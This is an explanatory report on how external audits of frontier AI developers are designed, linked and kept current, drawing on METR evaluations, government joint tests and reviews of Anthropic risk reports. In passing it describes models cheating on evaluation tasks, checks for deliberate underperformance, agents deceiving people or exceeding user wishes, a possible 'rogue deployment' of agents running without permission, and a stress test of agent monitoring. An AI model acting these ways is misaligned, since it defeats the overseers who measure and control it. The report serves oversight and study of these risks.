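# Repeated external audits of frontier AI systems: how separate audits are designed, linked and kept current

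## What separate audits are and how a series of them is laid out

Frontier AI systems are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, built by a small number of companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. An external audit is an examination of such a system, or of its developer, by people outside the company who have some access that the public lacks. In practice, one audit covers one developer, or at most a few, over some weeks or months, and examines one or two uses of the system. An audit series is a set of such audits meant to be read together. Most audits published so far were arranged one at a time, under separate contracts, so a reader who wants a single picture of the industry has to combine audits that are not fully comparable.

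### Evaluation, verification and audit

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a paper with authors from more than twenty organisations, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define several terms that people use loosely. To evaluate is to measure or characterise some property of a system or of the organisation that runs it, such as how long a programming task a model can finish. To verify is to confirm whether one specific claim is true, such as a company's figure for the computing power used in training. An assessment is either activity or both. An audit is a systematic, evidence-based assessment in which a qualified party gives assurance that a company's statements are accurate or that the company meets applicable standards. Their full version, the frontier AI audit, requires both evaluation and verification, as well as deep access to non-public information. They wrote that it did not yet exist,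 though they also counted a review of an Anthropic risk report by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, among the first examples at the lowest of their assurance levels.

METR has done work of both kinds. In June 2026 METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, by running it on a suite of software tasks. A month earlier METR (2026) had reviewed part of a risk report, a developer's periodic statement of the risks its models pose. In that report, Anthropic argued that there was very low catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. METR read non-public material from the company and concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. The risk may still be very low, since METR's conclusion was about the support for the claim.

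METR has been wary of the word "audit". According to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, an older post, it "has not intended to claim to have audited anything". This caution makes sense if an audit implies assurance. But for a series, a wider definition that includes any outside examination with privileged access is more useful, because most of the material that could be linked consists of evaluations of what models can do.

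### Unit, window, setting and access

The unit of audit is what the verdict is about, which may be a model, a product built on it, or a whole company. A verdict can be right about its unit and still mislead. Brundage and colleagues call one form of this "portfolio blindness". A developer runs many systems at once, including research models, partner previews and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product, so an auditor may establish that the flagship is well controlled while the developer is also running something riskier. Anthropic in 2026 is an example. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models that METR learned of under the codenames Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, with training runs that ended between July and October. An audit of only the newest public Claude model would not have covered them.

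The audit window is the period in which the auditors gathered their evidence, and it can end well before the report is published. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot exercise with four companies, has a stated window of 16 February to 16 March 2026. METR's *Featured Research* page lists its publication date as 19 May, so the newest evidence was 64 days old when the report came out.

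The deployment setting is where and how the model runs. It may run inside the company, in a public app, or through an API (the interface other firms' software uses to call the model), in each case with particular tools and safeguards. Brundage and colleagues list system prompts, input and output filters, routing between models, tool access, memory and rate limits among the things that can vary even when the model is the same. They point out that a small change to one of these, such as a looser filter, can alter how much harm a misuser could do.

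Auditors can have four main kinds of access. With outputs only, the auditor sends requests and reads the answers, as a customer would, perhaps before release. With reasoning text, the auditor also reads the chain of thought, which the model writes out before it answers. The third kind is access to internal documents, including safety analyses, records of decisions and incident logs. The fourth is access to the model's internals, meaning its weights and the activity inside the network. Auditors call access to outputs alone black-box, full access to the internals white-box, and the range in between grey-box. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, say that academic researchers and civil society typically have black-box access, trusted third-party auditors grey-box, regulators grey-box or white-box, and the company's own staff white-box.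 This may overstate the access third-party auditors have, since Brundage and colleagues, describing the situation in December 2025, found that most evaluators had only black-box access.

The four kinds do not form a ranking in which each includes the one below it. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR the raw chain of thought and written answers to a questionnaire. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic gave METR (2026) an unredacted copy of its sabotage risk report, together with other materials. Neither exercise ranks above the other, because each gave METR material that the other did not call for.

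### A coverage grid with 48 cells

Suppose an evaluator wants to follow four developers for a year across three settings (internal use, the public app and the API), with one audit window per quarter. That gives 4 × 3 × 4 = 48 combinations. A coverage grid is a table of these combinations that marks which ones someone has audited. If the budget pays for 12 audits, 36 cells will stay empty, and the evaluator has to choose which ones when designing the series.

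One option is to run all 12 audits in the first quarter, covering every developer in every setting. This gives the cleanest comparisons between companies and between settings, but no information about the other nine months. The evaluator could instead use the 12 audits to follow a single developer through all three settings and all four quarters, which leaves three companies unexamined. A third option is to audit three developers' APIs every quarter. This works well for tracking change but provides no information about internal use, the setting outsiders can see least of.

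The evaluator could also spread the audits evenly, as in this layout, where a dash marks a quarter in which nobody audits that developer.

| Developer | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 | Quarter 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | internal | app | API | – |
| B | – | internal | app | API |
| C | API | – | internal | app |
| D | app | API | – | internal |

Each developer is audited once in each setting, and each quarter contains one audit of each setting. This spreads the audits evenly, but any two of the 12 differ in at least two of developer, setting and quarter. If developer A's API does worse in the third quarter than developer C's did in the first, the gap may reflect the companies or six months of change across the industry, and the evaluator can't tell which from those two results alone. The evaluator can estimate the separate effects by assuming that developer, setting and quarter each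 shift the result by a fixed amount, independently of one another. That means estimating nine quantities (a baseline, three differences between developers, two between settings, three between quarters) from 12 results, which leaves very little data to test the assumption. Using one of the 12 audits to repeat an earlier pairing of developer and setting would show change directly, but would leave another pairing unaudited.

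An even spread also gives every cell the same attention, although some are more worth auditing than others. Brundage and colleagues warn that it is easy to audit what is most legible instead of what matters most for risk.

### What the record of each cell has to hold

A filled cell is of little use to a later auditor if its record contains only a score or a verdict. To compare it with another cell, the auditor needs at least the following.

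| Entry | What it should state |
|---|---|
| Checkpoint | The exact saved version of the model; several can carry the same public name |
| Harness | The software, tools and budget around the model during the test |
| Safeguards | Which filters and other protections were on, and which were off |
| Elicitation effort | How hard the auditors worked to bring out the model's best performance |
| Number of runs | How many times the model attempted each task |
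| Scoring rule | What counted as success, and what happened to runs with cheating |
| Access | Which kinds of access the auditors had |
| Redactions | What the auditors took out at the developer's request, and whether it bore on the conclusions |

Past audits illustrate nearly every row. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes OpenAI as saying that it gave METR's predecessor at the Alignment Research Center several early versions of GPT-4 to test, but not the one it later deployed, and that the testers could not fine-tune the model (train it further). A reader who knew only that outsiders had tested "GPT-4" would get both the checkpoint and the elicitation wrong. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, whose name suggests it lacked the usual safeguards, so each result needs a note of which version produced it.

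Even an auditor who hides nothing may change the harness between models. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* page says that METR ran most models in the same standard agent software but modified it slightly for o1 and o1-preview. The same page gives about eight runs per task. With eight runs, if a model's true success rate on a task is one half, the observed rate has a standard error of about 18 percentage points. The overall estimate is far more precise because it draws on more than a hundred tasks, but a later auditor who repeats only a handful of them needs to know how many runs each result is based on.

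The same test runs can give different figures under different scoring rules. METR reported that its measurement for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating by the model.

Auditors have the least control over redactions. METR states in its four-company report that, except where the text notes otherwise, no additional redacted information was important to its conclusions. After a later METR exercise at Anthropic, the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that Anthropic had "redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder for others to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints his post.

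Published records rarely include all of this information. Brundage and colleagues found that the documents companies release with their models often omit the methods used in outside tests, and that some do not name the evaluators.

### METR's list as a real grid

The list of model evaluation reports in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* shows how such a grid fills up in practice. It contains 15 reports, dated from 17 March 2023 to 22 September 2026, and METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists the same 15. The table sorts the models by developer and by the year of the report.

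| Developer | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | GPT-4o, o1-preview | o1, GPT-4.5, o3 and o4-mini, GPT-5, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Anthropic | Claude | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (original) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| DeepSeek, Qwen | – | – | DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, "DeepSeek and Qwen" | – |
| Google, Meta, xAI | – | – | – | – |

METR labels 12 of the reports "Partnership" and three "No company involvement". Nine name OpenAI models and five name Anthropic models, including two that name both. None names a model from Google, Meta or xAI, although xAI has provided access and tokens. The list spans 15 calendar quarters, which makes 75 combinations of company and quarter for these five American companies. METR published a report in 12 of them, seven for OpenAI and five for Anthropic. Separating deployment settings would add more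 combinations.

The three reports without company involvement cover the Chinese DeepSeek and Qwen models. They do not meet the definition of an external audit, since METR had only the access available to the public. They may still be as thorough as the other reports. As Vadlamani and colleagues note, DeepSeek and Qwen publish some of what other developers keep secret, so anyone can evaluate their models independently.

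The reports are also unevenly spaced. Nine of the 15 date from 2025, almost 17 months passed between the earliest report and the next, and none appeared between 19 November 2025 and 26 June 2026. METR also publishes a good deal outside this list, and it dates several of those pieces to that last gap: the review of Anthropic's sabotage report, a three-week attempt to defeat Anthropic's internal monitoring of its agents, the review of the research-automation argument, and the four-company report, in which Google and Meta took part. METR's *Updates* page also lists a similar stress test at OpenAI in October 2026 and reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report. METR keeps a running table of measurements, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, for models already on public release. It has measured Google and xAI models in this way, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok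 4.

So a blank in the list means only that METR has not issued a report of that type. British and American government institutes also test models before release. Anyone who wanted the industry's actual grid would have to collect records from all of these places and decide which cell each record belongs in.

### Why audits stay separate

Confidentiality does much to keep audits separate. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about a developer's unreleased model, and they refer to it by codename. Two teams in the same office presumably cannot freely compare notes on two companies' models. Contracts also limit what METR can share. It evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post about it. Developers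 have some reason for caution. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its API keys, which was for public models, and later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive.

Pre-release audits fall at different times because each has to fit between a nearly finished checkpoint and the company's chosen launch date, and companies choose different dates. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025), for instance, mentions a test of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before its release that month.

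There are also too few people to do the work. Business Standard put METR's staff at around 35 in 2026 and reported that its chief executive, Beth Barnes, saw the shortage as one of talent, not money; the organisation had secured commitments of about $71 million in six months. Haggstrom's *The situation we are in* includes a first-person account of METR and other independent groups struggling to run all the assessments that companies and governments ask of them. This testimony comes from the evaluators' side, and they have an interest in being thought overstretched, but the sparse grid above is consistent with it.

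Laws also differ, so an auditor working to one will collect evidence that another does not require. Brundage and colleagues compared California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act with the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. They found that the European code fully covers intentional misuse and unintended behaviour, while the two state laws cover them only partly. The European code partly covers harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, which the state laws omit.

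There are four views on how to organise repeated external audits. One is to audit each model before release, while a bad result can still delay it. Another, which METR adopted as a plan in 2025, is to assess each company as a whole at intervals and combine the assessments into a public one for the industry. A third is to place resident evaluators with standing access inside the companies, which Anthropic has committed to doing, as McCandlish's post in ETV Bharat confirms. The fourth, favoured by Brundage and colleagues, is to have many independent auditors who work to shared standards and state how much assurance each audit gives. They differ on five questions: whether results from different audits can be compared on one scale, how partial results can support an overall conclusion, how long a finding holds before the next audit, whether a finding in one deployment setting holds in another,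 and whether outsiders can check the combined conclusion.

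## The case for auditing each model before release

Before a company releases a model, it can postpone the launch, add safeguards or limit who gets access. These steps are harder once customers depend on the model, and a company can't take back weights it has published. An audit before release gives the company outside evidence in time to act on it.

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it wrote in the model's system card, the safety document that accompanies a release, that it was treating GPT-5 as "High" capability in biology and chemistry under its own risk framework. It therefore launched the model with automated monitors that screen all traffic for dangerous biology. OpenAI made that judgement itself, but an external audit finding that arrived in time could have had the same effect.

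A coming release also gives auditors a specific model to examine. For GPT-5, METR assessed autonomy, Apollo Research tested for deception, Pattern Labs tested hacking skills and FAR.AI looked for ways around the safeguards. Their methods and access differed, but readers can consider the findings together because they all concern the same named model. An auditor of a whole company would first have to establish which models it was running. Naming the model also helps later auditors know which report to compare its successor with.

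### From first access to published report

METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, includes a dated log of the audit. The table combines that log with the release date from OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025).

| November 2025 | Step |
|---|---|
| 4th | METR receives an early checkpoint |
| 5th | METR gains access to the model's reasoning text and sends OpenAI a checklist of questions |
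| 7th | METR receives another checkpoint |
| 10th | OpenAI answers the most critical questions |
| 11th | OpenAI tells METR to treat the checkpoint of the 7th as final |
| 12th | OpenAI warns that a bug may have affected this checkpoint and that METR should ideally repeat its tests |
| 14th | METR sends OpenAI a preliminary report |
| 19th | OpenAI releases the model and METR publishes |

Auditors first need to elicit a model's full abilities, because a model that fails for lack of time or tools looks safer than it is. METR allowed up to 32 million tokens (short pieces of text) per attempt, its largest budget to that date, though tokens beyond 5 million helped only modestly. It also tried OpenAI's Codex software as the harness, but the model did worse than with METR's own harness.

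The main test was a set of 170 software tasks, most of which human contractors had been timed completing. METR used the model's successes and failures to estimate its time horizon, which is how long a task takes skilled humans when the model completes such tasks at a given success rate. At a 50% success rate, the time horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes.

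METR then checked whether the estimate could be far too low. An automated monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs as possible cheating, and staff confirmed 14. Scoring those 14 as failures lowered the estimate by about an hour. Leaving out seven faulty tasks raised it to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR also looked through 81 transcripts for signs that the model was underperforming on purpose. It found none, but it called this evidence weak and expected that such a model could easily recognise a METR test.

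Test runs can't answer some questions. METR asked OpenAI whether it had suppressed relevant capabilities, whether training had put direct pressure on the model to hide its reasoning, and whether the company knew of evidence against METR's results. OpenAI's answers were reassuring, and METR assumed they were true. In Brundage and colleagues' terms, METR evaluated the model but did not verify the company's claims about it.

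The last step before publication is the developer's review. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI had to approve METR's text. They had an informal understanding that OpenAI would look only for confidential material, and METR reported that it changed no conclusions as a result of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. This is a serious gap in the case for pre-release audits, because an audit puts little pressure on a company to change or delay a release if the company can keep bad findings from the public.

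### The two verdicts and their margins

| | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max |
|---|---|---|
| Testing time | Three weeks | Two weeks |
| Access | Reasoning text in some tests; background information from OpenAI | Two checkpoints; reasoning text; answers to the checklist |
| Questions | Could it speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, mislead them or sabotage their work, or survive and spread on its own? | Could it, or its near successors, automate AI research or survive and spread on their own? |
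| 50% time horizon | About 2 hours 15 minutes | 2 hours 42 minutes |
| Verdict | Unlikely in each case | Low risk on both counts |
| Reach of the verdict | A further gain no larger than the one from o3 to GPT-5 | Six months of development on trend |

METR dropped sabotage as a general question from the second evaluation. It had struggled to decide which kinds of sabotage to cover, and thought a convincing answer might need much deeper work with the developer.

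Both verdicts also covered models that did not yet exist. METR judged that its conclusions about GPT-5 would probably still hold after one more improvement as large as the one from o3, an earlier OpenAI model, to GPT-5. That improvement had raised the time horizon by half, from about an hour and a half to two and a quarter hours. Another 50% rise would give about 3 hours 20 minutes, so GPT-5.1-Codex-Max fell within the margin.

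Nobody can tell whether a new model falls within such a margin without testing that model. METR acknowledged this circularity and in November used a period of time instead. It resampled its data many times, and each sample gave an estimate of the model's current horizon and of how fast OpenAI's models had been improving. METR projected each pair of estimates forward and took the 97.5th percentile. It also started the projection 60 days early, in case OpenAI had been using similarly capable models internally before the release. This gave a worst-case horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. For comparison, a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes that doubles every four months, the faster of two trends METR considered, reaches about 7 hours 40 minutes after six months, or nearly 11 hours with the 60-day allowance.

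METR considered most reasonable ways of making this projection and put the upper bound at 20 hours. It thought even that was too low for either of the two kinds of catastrophic risk it had examined. For research to speed up tenfold, people would have to spend less than a tenth of their original working time on it. METR argued that reviewing and correcting AI-written code takes more than that, at least in some areas. It also pointed out that agents do worse in messy real settings than on benchmarks. For example, agents that solved hour-long coding problems had made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine.

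This last step depends more on judgement than on measurement, because no experiment had shown how long a horizon would be dangerous. The projection also assumed no exceptional algorithmic breakthrough and no unusually large increase in computing power, and the developer is best placed to know about either.

### Joint tests by government institutes

Institutions could expand release-style testing by dividing it among themselves. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, founded in 2024, connects government bodies in nine countries and the European Union. Its first three joint exercises were meant to improve testing methods rather than inform a release, but they show what happens when several institutions try to run the same tests.

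In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes all tested Llama-3.1 405B, a publicly available model. On school mathematics problems, the model scored 89.9% in Singapore's test and 96.4% in the American one, although both teams had given it the same eight worked examples. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, reports that the teams compared code and transcripts and found that they had extracted answers differently and allowed the model different amounts of text. After corrections, Singapore's figure was 96.2%. On a reading test, the teams deliberately varied their instructions, and scores ranged from 73.3 to 82.7. The British and American teams had reported margins of error below half a point, which covered random variation but not the choice of instructions.

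Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led a second exercise on whether models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources in *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

The third exercise was much larger and tested agents, models that use tools to carry out tasks. Singapore ran the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, while other members translated the tasks and checked the results in their own languages. *International joint testing exercise*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, gives a total of about 1,500 tasks in nine languages. The highest pass rate in any language was about 57% for one model and 35% for the other, compared with highs of about 99% in the earlier exercise with conversational tasks.

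That contrast reflects more than safety. Under the scoring rules in *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), an agent also failed if it refused a harmless request or, in some scenarios, if it couldn't operate the tools. With only about 160 tasks per language, a pass rate of 40% has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so the slight advantage the exercise found for English may be noise.

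Using AI models as graders would make repeated audits cheaper, but in this exercise the two judge models disagreed with human graders on about 23% and 28% of cases, and they were more lenient than the humans in most languages.

For the cybersecurity part, the British, Australian and EU teams agreed on a common baseline, then varied one setting at a time. Doubling the token limit produced almost no extra successes. The agents ran into bugs in the test machines on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed, so their scores may have been too low.

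Joint testing seems workable, but only with a lot of coordination on the details. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced the network's first guidance on best practice, which covers comparability and elicitation. In the third exercise, the institutes also gave up one of the main attractions of a release audit by anonymising the models as A to F, so outsiders cannot link the results to a named system.

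### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their in-house safety tests on each other's models. This was not independent auditing, because the companies are competitors, each chose its own tests, and each was publishing findings about a rival that would do the same in return. The tests also came after release, when the models were already on sale. By the time the companies published their findings on 27 August, OpenAI had launched GPT-5.

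The findings were mixed for both companies' models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025), Anthropic's report, said that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as Anthropic's own models or better overall. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were often more willing to help simulated users with clearly harmful requests. Every model except o3 struggled to some degree with sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). OpenAI (2025) found that Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 were good at following their operator's instructions when users tried to override them, but less resistant than o3 and o4-mini to jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's safety training). In tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time.

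Both companies cautioned against exact comparisons. Anthropic had built its test software for Claude, which is almost certainly why GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes in using tools in about 6% of all transcripts. In a test of covert sabotage, Claude models succeeded far more often than OpenAI's, and Bowman and colleagues attributed most of the gap to the same kind of problem. A Claude model also assigned many of the scores, although it usually couldn't see which model it was scoring.

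The exchange put each company's models through tests that that company's staff had not designed. But Bowman and colleagues expected such exercises to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing because they take so much organising, and thought publishing test materials would scale better. OpenAI thought independent bodies such as the American and British institutes were particularly valuable for building standard test software.

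### Short deadlines, changing checkpoints and internal use

Two or three weeks is a short time for an audit, and FAR.AI had only one week for GPT-5, in which it did 80 hours of work. After the bug warning on 12 November, METR had two days before it sent OpenAI a draft and a week before the release. The best defence of working this quickly is that a rough answer is enough when a model is far from dangerous. If METR had counted cheating as success and left out the seven faulty tasks, its estimate of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon would have been about 5 hours 15 minutes, roughly double the main estimate, and METR would still have seen little cause for concern.

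But the confidence interval for that more generous estimate went up to 17.4 hours, close to the 20-hour ceiling METR had set for models six months later. The estimate was biased upwards, since METR had looked for faulty tasks only among failed runs. Even so, the margin was small, and as models get closer to a threshold, a twofold error will be enough to change the verdict. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) called the GPT-5 evaluation "a big step forward", and added that keeping the approach usable as models improved would take considerable work.

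The model tested in a release audit may also differ from the one released. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR collected its main results after the bug warning, but some supporting evidence came from an early checkpoint, including three of the five attempts at each of two very long tasks. Even when the checkpoint is right, the settings can differ. OpenAI ran its own severe-risk tests of GPT-5 with verbosity, which controls the length of answers, set higher than customers could select. An auditor can reduce this problem by repeating a few tests on the released version, if the developer confirms which version that is.

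The hardest objection to answer is that companies use models internally before releasing them. If the worry is that the public will misuse a model, release is the right moment to intervene. METR's evaluations were about other dangers, such as a model speeding up AI research inside the company or being stolen before launch. METR noted in the GPT-5 system card that if it had found significant risks of this kind, the best time to reduce them would already have passed when it got access. The release date therefore matters least for the risks these two audits examined.

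METR's remedy was to assess these risks before or during training, with a margin for further development. A release audit can do this for the next generation of models, but only if another audit follows before the margin runs out. METR published its next evaluation of an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 26 June 2026, about five weeks after the six months ended.

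## The case for assessing whole companies at intervals

Audits tied to model releases depend on launch dates, so they can leave gaps like the one after GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Evaluators who assess the company itself every few months can set the dates in advance, so audits still happen in a year with few launches.

The main reason to assess whole companies at intervals is that they start using models internally before a release audit can affect that use. If a model never goes on sale, its internal use never leads to a release audit at all. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic claims that misaligned models (models with aims their developer did not intend) are more likely to cause a catastrophe through the company's own use than through customers' use. If Anthropic is right, release audits are worst at covering the more dangerous kind of use.

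The risk also depends on what the company does with the model. The same checkpoint would be riskier at a company that let it change important code without human review than at one that didn't. Much of Anthropic's August report covers such practices, including how the company trained its models, how it reviews a model before staff can use it, how staff check code changes and how well the company protects the weights. An evaluator who has access only to the model can't examine any of these.

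Anthropic disclosed one such lapse in the same report. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company had failed to notice an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automated filters that look for dangerous content. It then raised its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. The fault was in the company's operations, so a two-week test of one model could easily have missed it. But Anthropic reported the gap itself, so the case doesn't show that outside assessors would have found it sooner.

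### METR's plan and the four-company exercise

METR set out its plan for company assessments in its *Progress Report* (2025), which covers September to November of that year. It aimed to assess regularly whether the frontier AI industry as a whole posed a significant near-term risk of loss of control, in which AI systems act against people's wishes and people can't stop them. METR didn't explain how it would combine its assessments of single companies into one for the industry.

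METR planned to start with four kinds of evidence: AI's real-world effects, tests of the most advanced models, extrapolation from past trends, and information it requested from the companies. The idea grew out of its GPT-5 evaluation, which had already considered the model's near successors as well as GPT-5 itself. METR told potential donors the programme could make excellent use of around $5 million in 2026.

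METR's *Progress Report* (2026) outlines the first exercise, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. METR had access to the most capable internal models at all four companies and to some non-public information, such as how the companies used these models themselves. It asked what AI agents inside the companies could do, whether they would attempt harmful actions, and whether such attempts could succeed despite the companies' safeguards.

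METR judged what the agents could do using six benchmarks (four of them its own), eight open-ended challenges, the companies' accounts of how they used agents, and public information about how AI performed in practice. One challenge was to hack METR's infrastructure. METR also considered missing evidence, reasoning that if agents could already do certain kinds of work unaided, signs of it should have turned up.

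For the question about harmful actions, METR collected incidents in which agents had deceived people or knowingly gone beyond what a user wanted. The incidents came from published system cards, METR's own tests and companies' private reports to METR. An auditor with access only to a model would not have seen the private reports.

METR then drew one set of conclusions about AI companies in general. It thought agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It also thought they could not have hidden a large one from a company that was actively investigating. METR needed all three parts of the exercise to reach these conclusions, because an agent poses little risk of this kind unless it is both capable and inclined to misbehave.

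For risks from misalignment, METR came to think that periodically assessing a company looked much more promising than assessing one model at its public release. It wrote that the project's breadth of analysis and depth of access had let it put a bound on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed. METR was writing for its supporters, so its account may be somewhat enthusiastic. It also said the project had demonstrated how to run such an assessment periodically, but a single round shows only that four companies were willing to take part once.

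### Eleven weeks at one company

METR's next exercise had a narrower subject and involved only Anthropic, which invited METR to study how far AI was speeding up the company's own research and development. METR's report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), came out on 5 November. METR worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The two organisations had started the process earlier in the year, McCandlish wrote in the post that ETV Bharat reprinted.

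Two of the main questions were whether Anthropic's internal capabilities were growing faster than before and how much of any change was due to AI, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. To answer them, METR received data on training and computing power, benchmark scores for unreleased models and the company's own estimates of progress. It also interviewed Anthropic's researchers and saw the results of informal staff polls on Slack. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic also gave six METR employees office space and access to its internal systems that autumn. McCandlish described the resident evaluators as a separate undertaking.

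METR compared how fast benchmark scores had risen before and after October 2025 and found that the pace had roughly doubled. It then considered whether Anthropic had been adding computing power faster than before, and was confident that this was not the reason. Staff told METR that they used the models mostly as assistants, and METR attributed most of the speed-up to this help from AI. Someone testing only released models could have attempted the benchmark comparison, but checking the growth in computing power requires the company's computing records.

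The company's records also let METR look back well beyond its eleven weeks, which a test of a model's current behavior can't do. METR used scores going back to March 2024 to estimate the earlier pace, and The Indian Express mentions an unreleased model from 2022 among those METR identified. The records also cover models the public can't see. Anthropic had published its own estimate of the speed-up with a released model, Haiku 5.5, and METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased ones.

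METR also reported that its understanding of what might slow Anthropic down over the next year changed several times during the assessment. If it had stopped after a month, it might have published a view that it later gave up. Even after eleven weeks, METR's researchers disagreed on some points, and much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted from the report had several plausible interpretations.

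| | February to March 2026 | August to October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Audit window | 29 days | 79 days |
| Main question | Could AI agents inside the companies act beyond human control, and would they? | Is AI speeding up the company's research, and by how much? |
| Material from the companies | Access to the most capable internal models; information on internal use; private incident reports | Training and computing data; scores of unreleased models; staff interviews and polls |
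| From end of window to publication | 64 days | 7 days |

The four-company design is better for comparing companies because all of them go through the same exercise in the same month. It also gives some basis for conclusions about the industry, which work at Anthropic alone could not provide. But METR had about a month for four companies in the first exercise and almost three months for one company in the second. If one team repeated the Anthropic assessment at each of the four companies in turn, the assessment windows alone would total 316 days, and the first result would be most of a year old when the last came in.

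A series could combine the two designs. In each round, evaluators would ask every company a short set of common questions and study one company in depth, a different one each time. With four companies and two rounds a year, each company would get a deep assessment every two years. Two years is a long time in this field, though the common questions would give some warning in between.

### Repeated reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

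A cheaper option is for the company to write its own risk assessment and have outsiders check it. Anthropic's current safety policy provides for this, according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The company is to publish a risk report every three to six months and "work towards" comprehensive outside review of these reports. METR reviewed a pilot report on sabotage in October 2025 and the sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026. It then reviewed one section of the February risk report in May and two sections of the August report in October and November.

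The May review concerned automated research and development. Anthropic had cited a survey of how its staff used its models. METR thought the results provided little evidence about the level of risk because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, the framing was poor, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative. METR's more basic objection was that Anthropic had considered what would happen if AI fully automated research, but had missed the possibility that AI could speed research up substantially before then.

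METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It based this on evidence from outside Anthropic's report, including its own evaluations and the lack of public reports since release that the model had automated any key field. So a review done some months after a model's release can draw on what has happened since, which makes the verdict more reliable but less useful as a warning.

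METR published two versions of this review, one covering Anthropic's text as first received and the other covering changes METR expected the company to make. METR advised readers to use the original. It had done something similar in March, when it reviewed versions of the sabotage report dated 11 February and 3 March. Covering both versions is good practice for a series of audits. When a company corrects its report after criticism, the review has worked, but later readers who see only the corrected text won't know what was wrong with the first.

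METR could also reuse what it had learned. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* acknowledges that it got some of the non-public evidence behind the February report through other work with Anthropic. A reviewer new to the company would have had to ask for this material or do without it.

METR was in a much stronger position when it reviewed the corresponding section of the August report, because it did so as part of the eleven-week assessment and had a private version of the report and extensive other data. The table lists its complaints from May beside the material it had by November.

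| Complaint in May | Material by November |
|---|---|
| The staff survey provided little evidence about risk | Benchmark scores over time, computing data and interviews; METR treated the new staff polls as very weak evidence |
| The argument missed acceleration before full automation | An eleven-week assessment with acceleration as its main subject |
| Anthropic should report evidence that gives earlier signs of progress | Scores for models that Anthropic had not yet released |

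METR's criticism of the argument turned out to matter most. In May, METR had said that Anthropic was overlooking the possibility of a large speed-up without full automation, and in the autumn it found that research at Anthropic had sped up with AI working mainly as an assistant. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the August report that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July had been low. But METR thought it plausible that these models had already crossed a threshold that Anthropic had set as an early warning.

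New evidence can't resolve every complaint. The miscounted answer, for example, needed a correction to the report. A later reviewer could mark each point on the earlier list as corrected, overtaken by better evidence or still open, so that a complaint doesn't get dropped just because the next report uses a different argument.

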